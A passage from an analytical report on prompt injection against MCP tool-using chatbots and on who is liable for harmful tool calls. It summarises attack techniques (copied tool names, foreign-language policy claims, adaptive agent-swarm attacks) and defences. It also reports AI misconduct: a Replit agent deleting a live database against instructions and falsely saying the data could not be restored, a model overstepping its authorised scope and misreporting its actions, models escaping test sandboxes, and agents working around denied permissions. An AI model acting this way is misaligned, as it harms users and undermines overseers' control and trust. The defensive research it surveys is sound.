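The choice of framework mattered less on average. Nine configurations had rates between 23% and 26%, including OpenAI's plain API, which has no framework. Two others did better by accident. Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6% because it does not allow two tools to have the same name, which blocked 14 scenarios in which the malicious server copied a legitimate tool's name. AG2's rate was 4.6% because it rarely completed the outgoing request. The model still wrote the harmful call, so AG2 might lose this protection if its developers changed how it runs tools.

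Despite these averages, the framework may still matter for a particular model. Across the nine similar configurations, the success rate against Llama 4 Maverick varied by 36.5 percentage points, and the median variation for a model was 10.2 points. A developer who tests a model in one framework should test it again before moving it to another.

### Scanning descriptions for instructions

A framework could check a tool's description for suspicious text before giving it to the model. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that flagged encoded text, descriptions longer than 500 characters, and wording typical of instructions. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios. It also wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions (7.2%) from ten public MCP servers.

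Only the check for instruction-like wording detected any attacks, and the other two checks produced only false alarms. The scanner missed attacks that presented the instruction as a company policy, used another language or placed the instruction outside the description. Missing attacks in other languages was serious, because scenarios that combined a foreign language with a claim about compliance succeeded in 66% of tests. Attacks that used invisible characters also got past the scanner, but none succeeded against the models in 209 tests.

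False alarms are hard to avoid because honest descriptions also contain instructions. Six of the nine harmless descriptions the scanner flagged mentioned another tool from the same server. The to-do company might tell the model to call `get_lists` before `delete_todo` to find the right item, which would make mistakes less likely but could trigger a warning. At a rate of 7.2%, someone with 50 honest tools could expect three or four false alarms.

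Shaikh and Montaruli also sent five reports about these weaknesses to four organisations, all of which rejected them:

- The maintainers of MCP's software development kit replied that hosts should protect users from changed descriptions by reviewing tool calls.
- LangChain replied to one report that its library should pass on a server's information exactly and was not the right place for validation. It closed a second, about skipped checks on tool inputs, on the grounds that the library was working as intended.
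- Microsoft replied, about its AutoGen framework, that an attacker would already have to control an MCP server, and that its documentation describes such servers as trusted.
- deepset, which makes Haystack, expected users to vet outside servers as they would any other API, but promised to make this clearer in its documentation.

The scanner's results make LangChain's position easier to defend, because a check that misses more than half of the scenarios could give developers false confidence. The argument for relying on trusted servers is weaker, because a provider can change a description after users have vetted it, and a trusted provider's tool can return text written by people users have no reason to trust.

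### Seven MCP hosts

Finished applications can add protections that a framework lacks. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, March 2026) tested seven MCP hosts in November 2025. The researchers connected each host to a server with poisoned tools and tried four attacks: reading sensitive files, logging the user's activity, creating a misleading link, and downloading and running a script.

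The researchers classified 16 of the 28 results as safe, 7 as partly safe and 5 as unsafe. All four attacks worked on Cursor, a code editor. The fifth unsafe result came from Cline, which ran the downloaded script even though it had detected and explained the attempt to read files. Five of the seven hosts did not check tool descriptions automatically, and the other two, Cline and Gemini CLI, checked them only partly.

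Some hosts were safe for reasons unrelated to detecting attacks. Gemini CLI and Claude Code run in a text terminal, where the researchers could not create a link with a hidden destination. Claude Desktop's model largely protected it by refusing to read the files or download the script.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the host, because the hosts did not all use the same model. Gemini CLI used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Langflow used a version of Claude Opus 4, and Cursor chose among several models by default. Claude Desktop and Claude Code both used Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Claude Desktop did better at protecting files and Claude Code did better at preventing logging. The host therefore probably makes some difference, but with only one reported result per attack, chance could also explain the gap. All these versions are now more than a year old.

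### Models that almost always resist

Only 0.4% of attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, but the remaining risk can still be large because an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt has a chance *p* of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For 200 attempts at 0.4%, this is 1 − 0.996<sup>200</sup>, or about 55%.

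Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, acknowledged that prompt injection was still unsolved. Responding to him in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison (2025) calls 99% "a failing grade" in application security because a determined attacker will look for whatever gets through the remaining 1%.

The 55% is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent. Shaikh and Montaruli's 0.4% is an average over many different attacks, not the chance that any one of them will work on the next try. When they repeated their whole experiment, 93.5% of the combinations gave the same result. An attacker may therefore gain almost nothing by sending the same failed message 200 times, and may need to send an effective one only once.

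Published tests of Anthropic's models show how much actual results can differ from the formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from the security company Gray Swan, and VentureBeat reports figures for Claude Opus 4.6 controlling a graphical interface. Anthropic's September 2026 system card includes a coding test of Claude Opus 5 with an injection filter switched on.

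| Model and source | Success per attempt | Attempts | If independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no safeguards (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, with filter (Anthropic) | 0.39% | 200 | 54% | 27.5% |

The measured risk is lower in every row, because successes cluster in the scenarios where the model is weakest. In the last test, at least one attack succeeded in 11 of 40 scenarios, while none of the 200 attempts worked in the other 29. Repetition still raised the risk from well under 1% for a single attempt to more than a quarter of the scenarios.

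### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who sees how a model responds can also revise the message and try again. Researchers call this an adaptive attack, in contrast to a static attack, whose wording stays fixed.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven models on 1,024 web tasks, comparing the original injections with attacks allowed up to 64 attempts. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. With up to 64 attempts, the success rate rose to 30.66% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% against GPT-5.5, and between 79% and 95% against the other five. GPT-5.5 had the lowest success rate for the original injections, so a buyer who relied on that test would have chosen a model much more vulnerable to repeated attempts than Claude Sonnet 5.

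The adaptive attacks were less effective when the attacker wanted the chatbot to change something, such as by deleting a list. Against Claude Sonnet 5, they succeeded on 7.90% of these tasks, compared with 40.57% of tasks where the attacker only wanted to influence the answer. A chatbot that is fairly hard to trick into making such changes may still be easy to trick into giving bad advice.

Google DeepMind tested some of the newest models with a stronger attacker. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, had 16 AI agents work together on each attack, sharing notes and the best attempts so far. In each of 100 scenarios, the agents tried to get the model to make a particular tool call unrelated to the user's request. The most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted in 87% of scenarios when the agents had 150 attempts, but in only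 66% with the full budget of 320. Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each resisted in just 1% of scenarios at the full budget.

The strength of the attacking model made a large difference. Weaker Gemini models almost never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts, while Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker succeeded in 13 of the 100 scenarios. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports that an adaptive attacker failed against Claude Sonnet 5 in all 900 attempts, but this may be because the attacker used GPT-4.1-mini, a much older model, to rewrite its messages.

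The DeepMind results do not measure the risk to an ordinary Gemini user. The researchers switched off Google's defences around the model, and most of the tool calls they tried to trigger were harmless in themselves. A model might have refused more often if asked to steal a password. However, many harmful actions look harmless to a model that lacks context. A call to `delete_todo` is routine, for example, and does not show whether the user still needed the item.

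Real attackers also face obstacles that these tests remove. They often do not know which tools a victim has connected, may not see whether an attempt worked, and risk detection if they try hundreds of times. But they can practise on their own accounts with the same public chatbot and send only the finished message. Such messages may work on more than one model, since 284 of the tasks in *BrowseSafe++* were vulnerable with all seven models.

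There are fewer reports of actual attacks than of successful laboratory ones. OpenAI said in November 2025 that it had not seen attackers make significant use of prompt injection, though it expected them to invest more in it. That assessment is now a year old, and a successful theft might go unnoticed if the chatbot also completed the user's request.

### Training and filters against adaptive attacks

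Model companies can train their models on adaptive attacks. *SecPO* (2026) reports that this training cut the success rate of attacks on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, to about a tenth of its previous level. The average cost of a successful attack rose from $5.92 to $34.90, which could deter attackers seeking data of little value, but not those who expect to find something like a company's passwords.

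The remaining attacks often presented the unwanted action as a necessary part of the user's task. In 75 of one set of 140 successful attacks, the model also completed the original task. Someone who asked the chatbot to tidy a groceries list could therefore find it tidied and have no reason to suspect that the model had also shared another list.

A host can add a separate filter that examines text before the model acts on it. OpenAI uses automated monitors partly because it can update them quickly when a new attack appears. Anthropic inspects tool results with what it calls probes. In its adaptive coding test, the probes reduced the share of attack attempts that succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 from 9.26% to 2.05%. The number of scenarios with at least one successful attack fell less sharply, from 31 to 18 out of 40.

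Anthropic's attacker had practised on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models, an advantage that a real attacker would usually lack. Even so, the gap between this test and a static one is large. On a benchmark of attacks that people had written for public competitions, Claude Fable 5.1 without the probes let through only 0.3% in coding scenarios after 15 attempts. Publishing only that figure would have made the model look far safer than the adaptive test suggests.

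Filters from other developers also become much less effective when attackers adapt. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences on a small open model. Averaged across the defences, the best static attack succeeded 21.7% of the time, and the best adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. Some of the defences that had looked strongest let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks.

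A filter often judges a piece of text without checking whether the resulting action serves the user's request. "Remove the old items first" could be sensible advice in a guide to organising lists or an attempt to destroy something the user needs. A limit enforced outside the model, such as an access token that doesn't permit deletion, works however convincing the attacker's instruction is.

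## Mistaken and harmful actions, and who answers for them

An access token that does not permit deletion also protects a to-do list when nobody is attacking it. Models misunderstand ordinary requests, and some users ask for things that harm other people. Suppose the to-do service also has tools for sharing lists. Harm could then arise in four ways without any hidden instruction:

- The model misreads the request. A user types "take Sam off the list" to get rid of the item "Phone Sam", and the model removes Sam, the flatmate, from the people who can open the list.
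- The model exceeds the task. The user asks which items are overdue, and the model names them and then deletes them.
- The user intends harm. Someone who has fallen out with Sam has the chatbot add 300 insults to a list the two still share.
- The tool works as asked but hurts someone else. The user shares a list with six dinner guests, who can now all read the entry about collecting Sam's prescription.

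The to-do company's server receives a valid token in every case, but the cases need different remedies. A model that understood people better would be less likely to confuse Sam with an item about Sam, but it could also write more hurtful insults. A developer can train a model to refuse to harass people, but that training would not help when the list is shared with the dinner guests. Sharing a list is an ordinary request, and only someone who knew how Sam felt about the prescription would have a reason to object.

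### What people expected in 2023

OpenAI raised several of these possibilities when it launched plugins. Red teamers inside and outside the company, who look for ways to make a system misbehave, had tested the plugins. According to OpenAI, they found that plugins released without safeguards could carry out sophisticated prompt injection, send fraudulent and spam emails, bypass safety restrictions, or misuse the information sent to them. These findings mostly concern deliberate misuse. OpenAI also mentioned mistaken actions by the model, but only as a general risk that would grow as plugins extended its use to new areas.

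For *OpenAI's red team*, Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of the 50 experts who had tested GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. One of them, the chemical engineer Andrew White, gave the model plugins that supplied scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers. The model suggested a compound that could act as a chemical weapon and found a place to make it. OpenAI used the finding to block such answers before the public release. Both plugins only retrieved information, so restricting only tools that can change something would not have stopped a malicious user from making the same request.

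Dan Hendrycks, another tester, asked what would happen if a chatbot could post people's private information online, access their bank accounts or "send the police to your house". He wanted much more robust safety tests before anyone gave AI systems that kind of power.

OpenAI argued for releasing plugins gradually. It began with a small group of users and developers to study how people used plugins and what went wrong, and planned to admit more as it learned. It also limited what the first tools could do. Programs in its code interpreter, for example, had no internet access. This made the tool less useful, but OpenAI considered it the right tradeoff to start with. Heather Frase, who had tested whether GPT-4 could help with crimes, told Murgia that testing had to continue after the launch because things behave differently in a real environment.

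Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation that objected to plugins altogether. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #1*, from the same spring, contains three arguments:

1. Plugins gave AI systems easy access to the world. Until then, a person had to read a model's text and decide whether to act on it. One proposal for controlling very capable future systems was to keep them in a "box" that let out only text, and plugins set the opposite precedent.
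2. Other models could use the same infrastructure. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to refuse some harmful requests, but a less careful developer's model might carry them out through the same plugins.
3. Competition would override caution. About a week after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic connected its own model to Zapier, a service that can act on more than 5,000 apps. The Center thought it likely that OpenAI's decision had put pressure on Anthropic.

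### Tests and incidents since then

*OpenAgentSafety* (2025) tested five models on more than 350 tasks with working tools, including a web browser, a file system and a messaging platform. Some simulated users had harmless aims and others wanted to cause harm. In tasks that gave the model an opening to act unsafely, the rate of unsafe behavior ranged from 51.2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 72.7% for OpenAI's o3-mini. The researchers designed the tasks to expose failures, so the figures do not measure how often a chatbot causes harm in ordinary use. Both models are also old by now.

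*AgentHarm* (2024) examined only malicious users. Its 110 tasks covered 11 kinds of harm, such as fraud and harassment, and each required the model to use tools, not just answer a question. Leading models of that year often complied with a plain request. When they refused, a simple jailbreak (wording meant to get round a model's training) could often make them comply, and they were still able to complete the task. A jailbroken chatbot with tools may therefore carry out harmful tasks as well as reveal dangerous information, which was the older worry about jailbreaks.

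In a well-known case from July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies, reported that a programming agent from the company Replit had deleted his live database after he had told it to make no further changes. The agent exceeded its task despite a clear instruction. It also wrongly told him that the data could not be restored, which could have led him to give up on recovering it.

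OpenAI found a similar combination in one of its own models in 2026. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and Codex in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor at being honest about what it had or hadn't done and at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It went ahead without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used external tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI had confirmed the decision.

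These two faults are worse together. If a model deletes overdue items without permission but reports it, the user can object and perhaps restore them, but if it conceals the deletion, the user may not notice until the items are needed. The same model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without human help, which may be related, since a model that persists through obstacles may also keep going when it ought to ask. Jain's comparison shows a decline from one version to the next, but not how often either model overstepped or how reliable the earlier one was.

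The most serious incidents of 2026 affected outside companies. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's models exploited security flaws and broke out of their testing environments before breaching Hugging Face. OpenAI had missed several warning signs, some of them weeks earlier. By October, AI companies had disclosed several cases in which their most advanced models hacked other systems, including government websites, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

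### How the 2023 arguments have held up

OpenAI's list of concerns was largely accurate. Within months, Johann Rehberger's demonstration with WebPilot confirmed the warning about prompt injection. ChatGPT would also send login credentials to PDF Exporter, which showed how easily a provider could obtain information to misuse. The list was weakest on harm that no person intended, the kind that Lemkin and Hugging Face suffered.

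The Center for AI Safety was right that chatbots would gain much wider access to the world, but the Hugging Face breach supports its objection to plugins less than it first appears to. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment through security flaws, without any ChatGPT user having to install anything. Even if OpenAI had never offered plugins to the public, it could still have tested models with tools and lost control of them. The breach bears more directly on the proposal to keep models in a box, because it shows that a developer can build a box and fail to keep a model inside it.

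The Center's prediction about shared infrastructure has also come true. Through MCP, a developer can connect the same server ChatGPT uses to a model that was never trained to refuse requests, and the to-do company may not know which model wrote a call. The amount of harm this has caused is harder to establish, because someone with such a model could also write the necessary tools without a standard.

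The evidence on competition is mixed. Anthropic may have been working on its Zapier connection before OpenAI announced plugins, since the two came only a week apart. OpenAI gave up a planned release in September 2026 while its rivals were launching new models, although Zeff calls this a rare case. Competitive pressure evidently does not always lead a company to release a model, but one cancellation is not enough to show that it seldom does.

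Gradual release let OpenAI learn about plugins while relatively few people used them. For instance, Salt Labs found login flaws, and the companies fixed them with no known attacks. But releasing a product to learn from it only works if the company acts on what it learns. OpenAI gave Rehberger little response and dismissed the findings of Iqbal and colleagues. The missed warnings before the Hugging Face breach suggest the same weakness three years later, this time inside the company. Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example of OpenAI's approach working, although that problem came to light before release.

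The Center's affiliated advocacy group now wants the government to set mandatory safety standards and require independent audits. It signed a letter to US Senate leaders calling for both, which ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, published in September. The signatories argue that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies choose to disclose. Their demands are reasonable given cases in which only the developer's employees could have seen the warning signs.

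### People outside the conversation

A user who connects an email account to a chatbot sees a consent screen, and may see another prompt before the chatbot sends a message. Other people whose information is in the account see neither. How a tool call affects them depends on their role in it.

A chatbot that reads a user's mail can expose other people's private information. Suppose Sam writes to the user, a friend, about a diagnosis, and the user later asks the chatbot to summarise the week's mail. The host puts Sam's message into the model's context, where the company that runs the model can process it. Sam told only one friend and has no way to find out that a company also received the message, so Sam can't object. The user did nothing unusual and may have had the right to show the message to someone else. A later tool call could also pass the diagnosis to another provider.

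OAuth does not help protect messages that other people sent the user in confidence, because the account belongs to the user, who may grant access to all of it. A narrower scope can exclude whole categories, such as contacts or sent mail, but mail providers do not usually offer a permission that excludes only confidential messages. The user would have to remember which messages were sensitive before making a routine request.

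A message that a chatbot sends from the user's account carries the user's name. If the model gives a plumber the wrong address, the plumber loses an hour and reasonably blames the user. The recipient also can't tell whether the user read the message before it was sent, which matters more for an apology or a job reference than for an address. Malicious users can also use chatbots for email fraud. A person used to have to write the messages, look up the recipients and answer the replies, but a chatbot with the right tools can do all of that for hundreds of people at once.

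OpenAI gave website operators some control over how its 2023 browsing plugin accessed their sites. The plugin followed `robots.txt`, a file listing the pages an operator does not want automated programs to fetch. It identified itself to each site as `ChatGPT-User`, and OpenAI published the network addresses it used, so operators could recognise its visits and block them. OpenAI also limited how often the plugin could visit a site, and had it cite the pages it used so that readers might visit them.

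Operators could therefore refuse access, unlike people named in private mail, but they had to know about the plugin and act, because access was allowed by default. `robots.txt` is also only a request, and OpenAI's promise to honour it covered OpenAI's own browser. A provider such as WebPilot, which fetched pages with its own software, could ignore it. These measures would not have helped Hugging Face, because its intruders entered without permission.

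Someone harmed in these ways may not know whom to tell. The plumber has no account with the company that runs the chatbot, and Sam may not know that a chatbot was involved. In 2023, Frase proposed a public ledger of incidents, modelled on systems for reporting security flaws and consumer fraud. A ledger could show that many plumbers had received wrong addresses from the same host, which no plumber could discover alone. It would miss harm that the victim never notices, such as the disclosure of Sam's diagnosis, unless the host or provider also had to report it.

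### Who could have prevented the harm

Responsibility may fall on the user, the company that runs the host, the developer of the model, or the provider of the tool. One way to approach the question is to see which of them could have prevented each of the four harms to Sam and the user:

| What happened | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The model removes Sam instead of the item "Phone Sam" | The developer, by training the model to ask when a request is ambiguous; the host, by showing the call to the user; the provider, by describing the two tools more clearly |
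| The model deletes overdue items after a question about them | The developer, by training the model to stay within the task; the host, by asking before a deletion; the provider, by keeping deleted items for a while |
| The user adds 300 insults to a shared list | The user; the developer, by training the model to refuse; the provider, by limiting how fast one person can add items |
| Six guests read about Sam's prescription | The user, by checking the list first; perhaps the provider, by offering private items |

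Most rows list several parties, which is one reason the law is hard to apply. In a dispute over the deleted items, the developer could blame the host for running the call without asking, and the host could blame the provider for making deletion permanent.

A company's terms of service can settle part of this. For example, they may require users to check a chatbot's work or limit what users can claim if something goes wrong. These terms apply between the company and the people who accepted them. Sam never accepted them, so the company would normally need another defence if Sam sued.

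Courts have decided few cases. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website had wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after booking. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia disagreed, held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, and awarded about C$650 in damages. The ruling makes it harder for a company to blame its own chatbot, but it does not bind other courts. The case concerned wrong information rather than a tool call, and the tribunal did not have to divide the blame among an airline, a separate model developer and a plugin provider.

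In the United States, the question of who is liable when an AI agent harms consumers is "wide open", according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) also found few precedents on who pays for the damage or how careful a developer has to be. Liability is also hard to assign because the developer and the user both shape what a model does.

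Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still argue that holding developers liable under current law would work better than new rules. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, that existing law offers a base to build on, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair and deceptive practices and state courts have centuries of experience applying general principles of liability to new situations.

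Ohm also explained that existing law may fall short because hacking and other crimes often require proof of intent, a standard that legislators wrote with human offenders in mind. The standard fits a user who tells a chatbot to break into someone's account, but it is much harder to apply if the user asked for something harmless and the model broke in on its own, because no person may have intended the crime.

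In a civil negligence claim, the victim usually has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care, but there is little agreement yet on what reasonable care means for a model that can choose among hundreds of tools. Ohm therefore urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, under which a developer pays for certain harms no matter how careful it was.

Strict liability would spare Sam from having to prove what went wrong in a developer's training methods, which an outsider can hardly investigate. It would also give developers a reason to prevent mistakes that no rule covers. The main argument against it is that a developer may have no control over the tools that others attach to its model. If the to-do company gives a deletion tool the misleading name `tidy_list`, a careful developer could have to pay for the provider's mistake. A law could let the developer recover the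 money from the provider, but that only helps if the provider can pay.

### Proposals in Congress

Lawmakers proposed several ways to divide liability in the autumn of 2026. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that Hawley introduced it with the Democrat Chris Murphy, and that it covers both civil and criminal liability for hacking incidents. This division makes sense when a user gives an agent far more access than a task requires. But recklessness normally means ignoring a known risk, so even if the bill reached beyond hacking, probably nobody would be liable for an honest mistake about Sam and a list.

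Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

The SAFE AI Act is broader. Its three sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline on November 19 in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The act would set safety requirements for the most advanced models, with civil penalties for violations, and leave states free to adopt stronger protections. Civil penalties usually go to the government, so they would punish a developer without compensating the victim.

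*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the discussion draft that followed would also hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The breach of Hugging Face is the obvious example, since the developer did not intend it and Hugging Face was not acting as its customer.

It is less obvious how that rule would apply to everyday tool calls. If a model removed Sam from a shared list by mistake, Sam could argue that this was an unintended action against a third party. If it deleted the user's own overdue items, the user would probably need a different claim, because they chose to use the chatbot. The user intended the 300 insults, so a court might have to decide whether the developer's intention or the user's counts. The same question would arise over the dinner guests, where the user meant to share the list but not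 to expose Sam.

The draft is not law and has one Republican backer. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. It concerns the most advanced models, so it may not cover harm from smaller ones, which can call the same tools.

The Trump administration relies on promises and warnings. On September 29, AI executives signed a commitment to safety values that President Trump called "morally binding". Ten days later, his AI task force warned companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, or face unspecified consequences. A duty to disclose could help someone like Sam only if the company knew that its model had caused the harm.

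Any of these rules would also depend on records. To show why a list disappeared, the user would need the original request, the tool's description at the time, the call and the server's reply. The host holds most of these records and the provider holds the rest, but a remote provider may have rewritten the description since then. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, recommended at the Senate hearing that developers also preserve a model's written reasoning. That could help distinguish a misunderstanding from a decision to exceed the task, although if a model is dishonest about its actions, its written reasoning may also be unreliable.

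## Permissions, confirmation and isolation

A tool call has no effect until the host carries it out, so the host can prevent some harms regardless of what the model writes. If the host never runs `delete_todo`, neither a misread request nor an instruction hidden in a shared list can delete anything through that tool.

### Permissions for single tools

Someone who only reads lists and adds items does not need the chatbot to delete any. In Codex, OpenAI lets users restrict a plugin's MCP server in their own configuration file, without editing the plugin. For the to-do company's remote server, the settings could look like this:

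```toml
[plugins."todo".mcp_servers.todo-online]
enabled = true
default_tools_approval_mode = "prompt"
enabled_tools = ["get_lists", "add_todo"]

[plugins."todo".mcp_servers.todo-online.tools.get_lists]
approval_mode = "approve"
```

The list of enabled tools omits `delete_todo`, so the model cannot use it. Codex asks the user before each call to `add_todo`, while the last line presumably approves `get_lists` in advance. These settings identify tools by name, so a dishonest provider could still change what `add_todo` does on its own server.

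Companies have similar controls over ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), an administrator can enable an app's read actions, its write actions or individual tools. The administrator also decides whether to allow all tools that a provider adds later, allow only those that read data, or hold new tools for review. Without such a rule, the to-do plugin could gain the ability to share lists with outsiders without the company's approval.

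Administrators can also limit a tool's arguments, for instance by restricting the `to` field of an email tool to addresses at the company's domain. ChatGPT enforces the limit on every call and gives the model the limit so that it can explain why a request won't work.

Permissions that cover a whole tool are often too broad. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who lets a chatbot email a brochure to a customer and clicks "Always Allow". The permission then covers every later recipient and attachment. The paper's alternative, ConLeash, offers narrower permissions tied to certain files and recipients, and asks the user again when a call goes beyond those limits. In recordings of 50 real sessions, it detected 278 of 291 such calls (95.5%). In a study with 16 users, people chose lasting permissions 3.5 times as often when they could limit them. ConLeash assumes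 that the MCP server is not malicious.

A user can also limit access to the account itself. With a read-only token, the to-do company's server refuses a deletion even if the host's settings would allow it. OpenAI's Atlas browser has a "logged out mode", in which the model acts without the user's credentials. Willison calls this very smart, since it keeps the model out of accounts it could misuse.

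Even exact permissions do not keep a model within its task. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that did more than they were asked to do without violating any permission. Agents also look for another way to do a task when the host denies a request. If the to-do list is a file on the user's laptop, a model without access to `delete_todo` could still erase the file with a command-line tool.

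### Labels set by the provider

To decide when to ask the user, a host needs to know what a tool does. Under MCP, a provider can describe this with annotations. OpenAI requires three of them for every tool in its directory and defines them as follows:

- **Read-only** (`readOnlyHint`): the tool retrieves or computes something without changing anything outside the conversation. Saving a file, queuing a job or sending a message makes the label false.
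- **Destructive** (`destructiveHint`): the tool can delete, overwrite, cancel, revoke access or do something irreversible. An undo button is not enough to make the label false.
- **Open-world** (`openWorldHint`): the tool deals with public or open-ended parties, such as websites or arbitrary email addresses. A tool confined to one private account can set this to false, even if it runs on a remote server.

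The to-do company might label its tools like this, with a fourth tool that shares a list with any email address:

| Tool | Read-only | Destructive | Open-world |
|---|---|---|---|
| `get_lists` | true | false | false |
| `add_todo` | false | false | false |
| `delete_todo` | false | true | false |
| `share_list` | false | true | true |

`share_list` deletes nothing, but the user cannot make people forget a list they have read.

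The protocol does not prevent a server from marking a tool as read-only when the tool deletes files. When contributors first discussed annotations, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a host would use a flag it couldn't trust, according to Model Context Protocol. One partial answer is for the host to act on an untrusted label only when doing so adds a precaution. If an unknown provider marks a tool as destructive, the host can ask the user for confirmation, since a wrong label would only cause an unnecessary prompt, but it should not skip that prompt because the same provider marks a tool as read-only. MCP's defaults are similarly cautious and treat an unlabelled tool as potentially destructive and open-world, but hosts vary in how strictly they apply these defaults.

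OpenAI likewise writes that annotations inform a host's safeguards but do not grant permission or replace confirmation of irreversible actions. Even an accurately labelled tool can bring another person's instructions into the context. `get_lists` is correctly labelled "open-world: false" by OpenAI's definition because it stays within one private account, but Sam, the flatmate, can write items on a shared list that the tool reads.

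A host could assign its own labels instead. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 classify tools by name, description and inputs. It assigned the same full set of action labels as a human for 69 of 100 tools it had not seen before. When Yan simulated a rule that blocked a whole category, such as deletion, 14% of the tools in that category got through. The classifier also relied on text from the provider, so a false description could mislead it too, though Yan did not test this. Yan concluded that the classifier was not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own.

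### Does confirmation make an action safe?

The July 2026 specification from Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call. In its whitepaper, OpenAI promises that ChatGPT asks before external write actions, but also describes a workspace setting that makes it ask only before important ones. Both the protocol and ChatGPT therefore rely on the user's approval as a major safeguard. This safeguard can work only if the approval prompt shows what the host is about to do, and the user understands it and is still reading prompts carefully.

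Some confirmation prompts contain almost no information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists ChatGPT Actions among the systems that asked "Allow this action?" without context, so users had to guess what they were allowing.

A confirmation prompt can be accurate and still omit information the user needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions get the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send the file. The request looks normal because the user has approved the auditor and the file has an ordinary name, but it doesn't show that the file contains the invoices.

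The researchers had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
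| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence added an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval included zero, so this further gain could be due to chance. People also took about twice as long to answer the better prompts, and they still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

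**What the user understands.** Developers' tools often show a raw command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 31 reports, the prompt was uninformative. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. In 80 reports, users had switched to automatic approval, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. (A report could fall into both groups.)

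Even when confirmation requests are in plain language, users approve some actions they did not ask for. Yan asked 113 people who did not work in software to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. It attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. Some of the approvals were reasonable, since most people would not mind an extra call to the airport to confirm a flight. But about a third of this group let the assistant read private messages.

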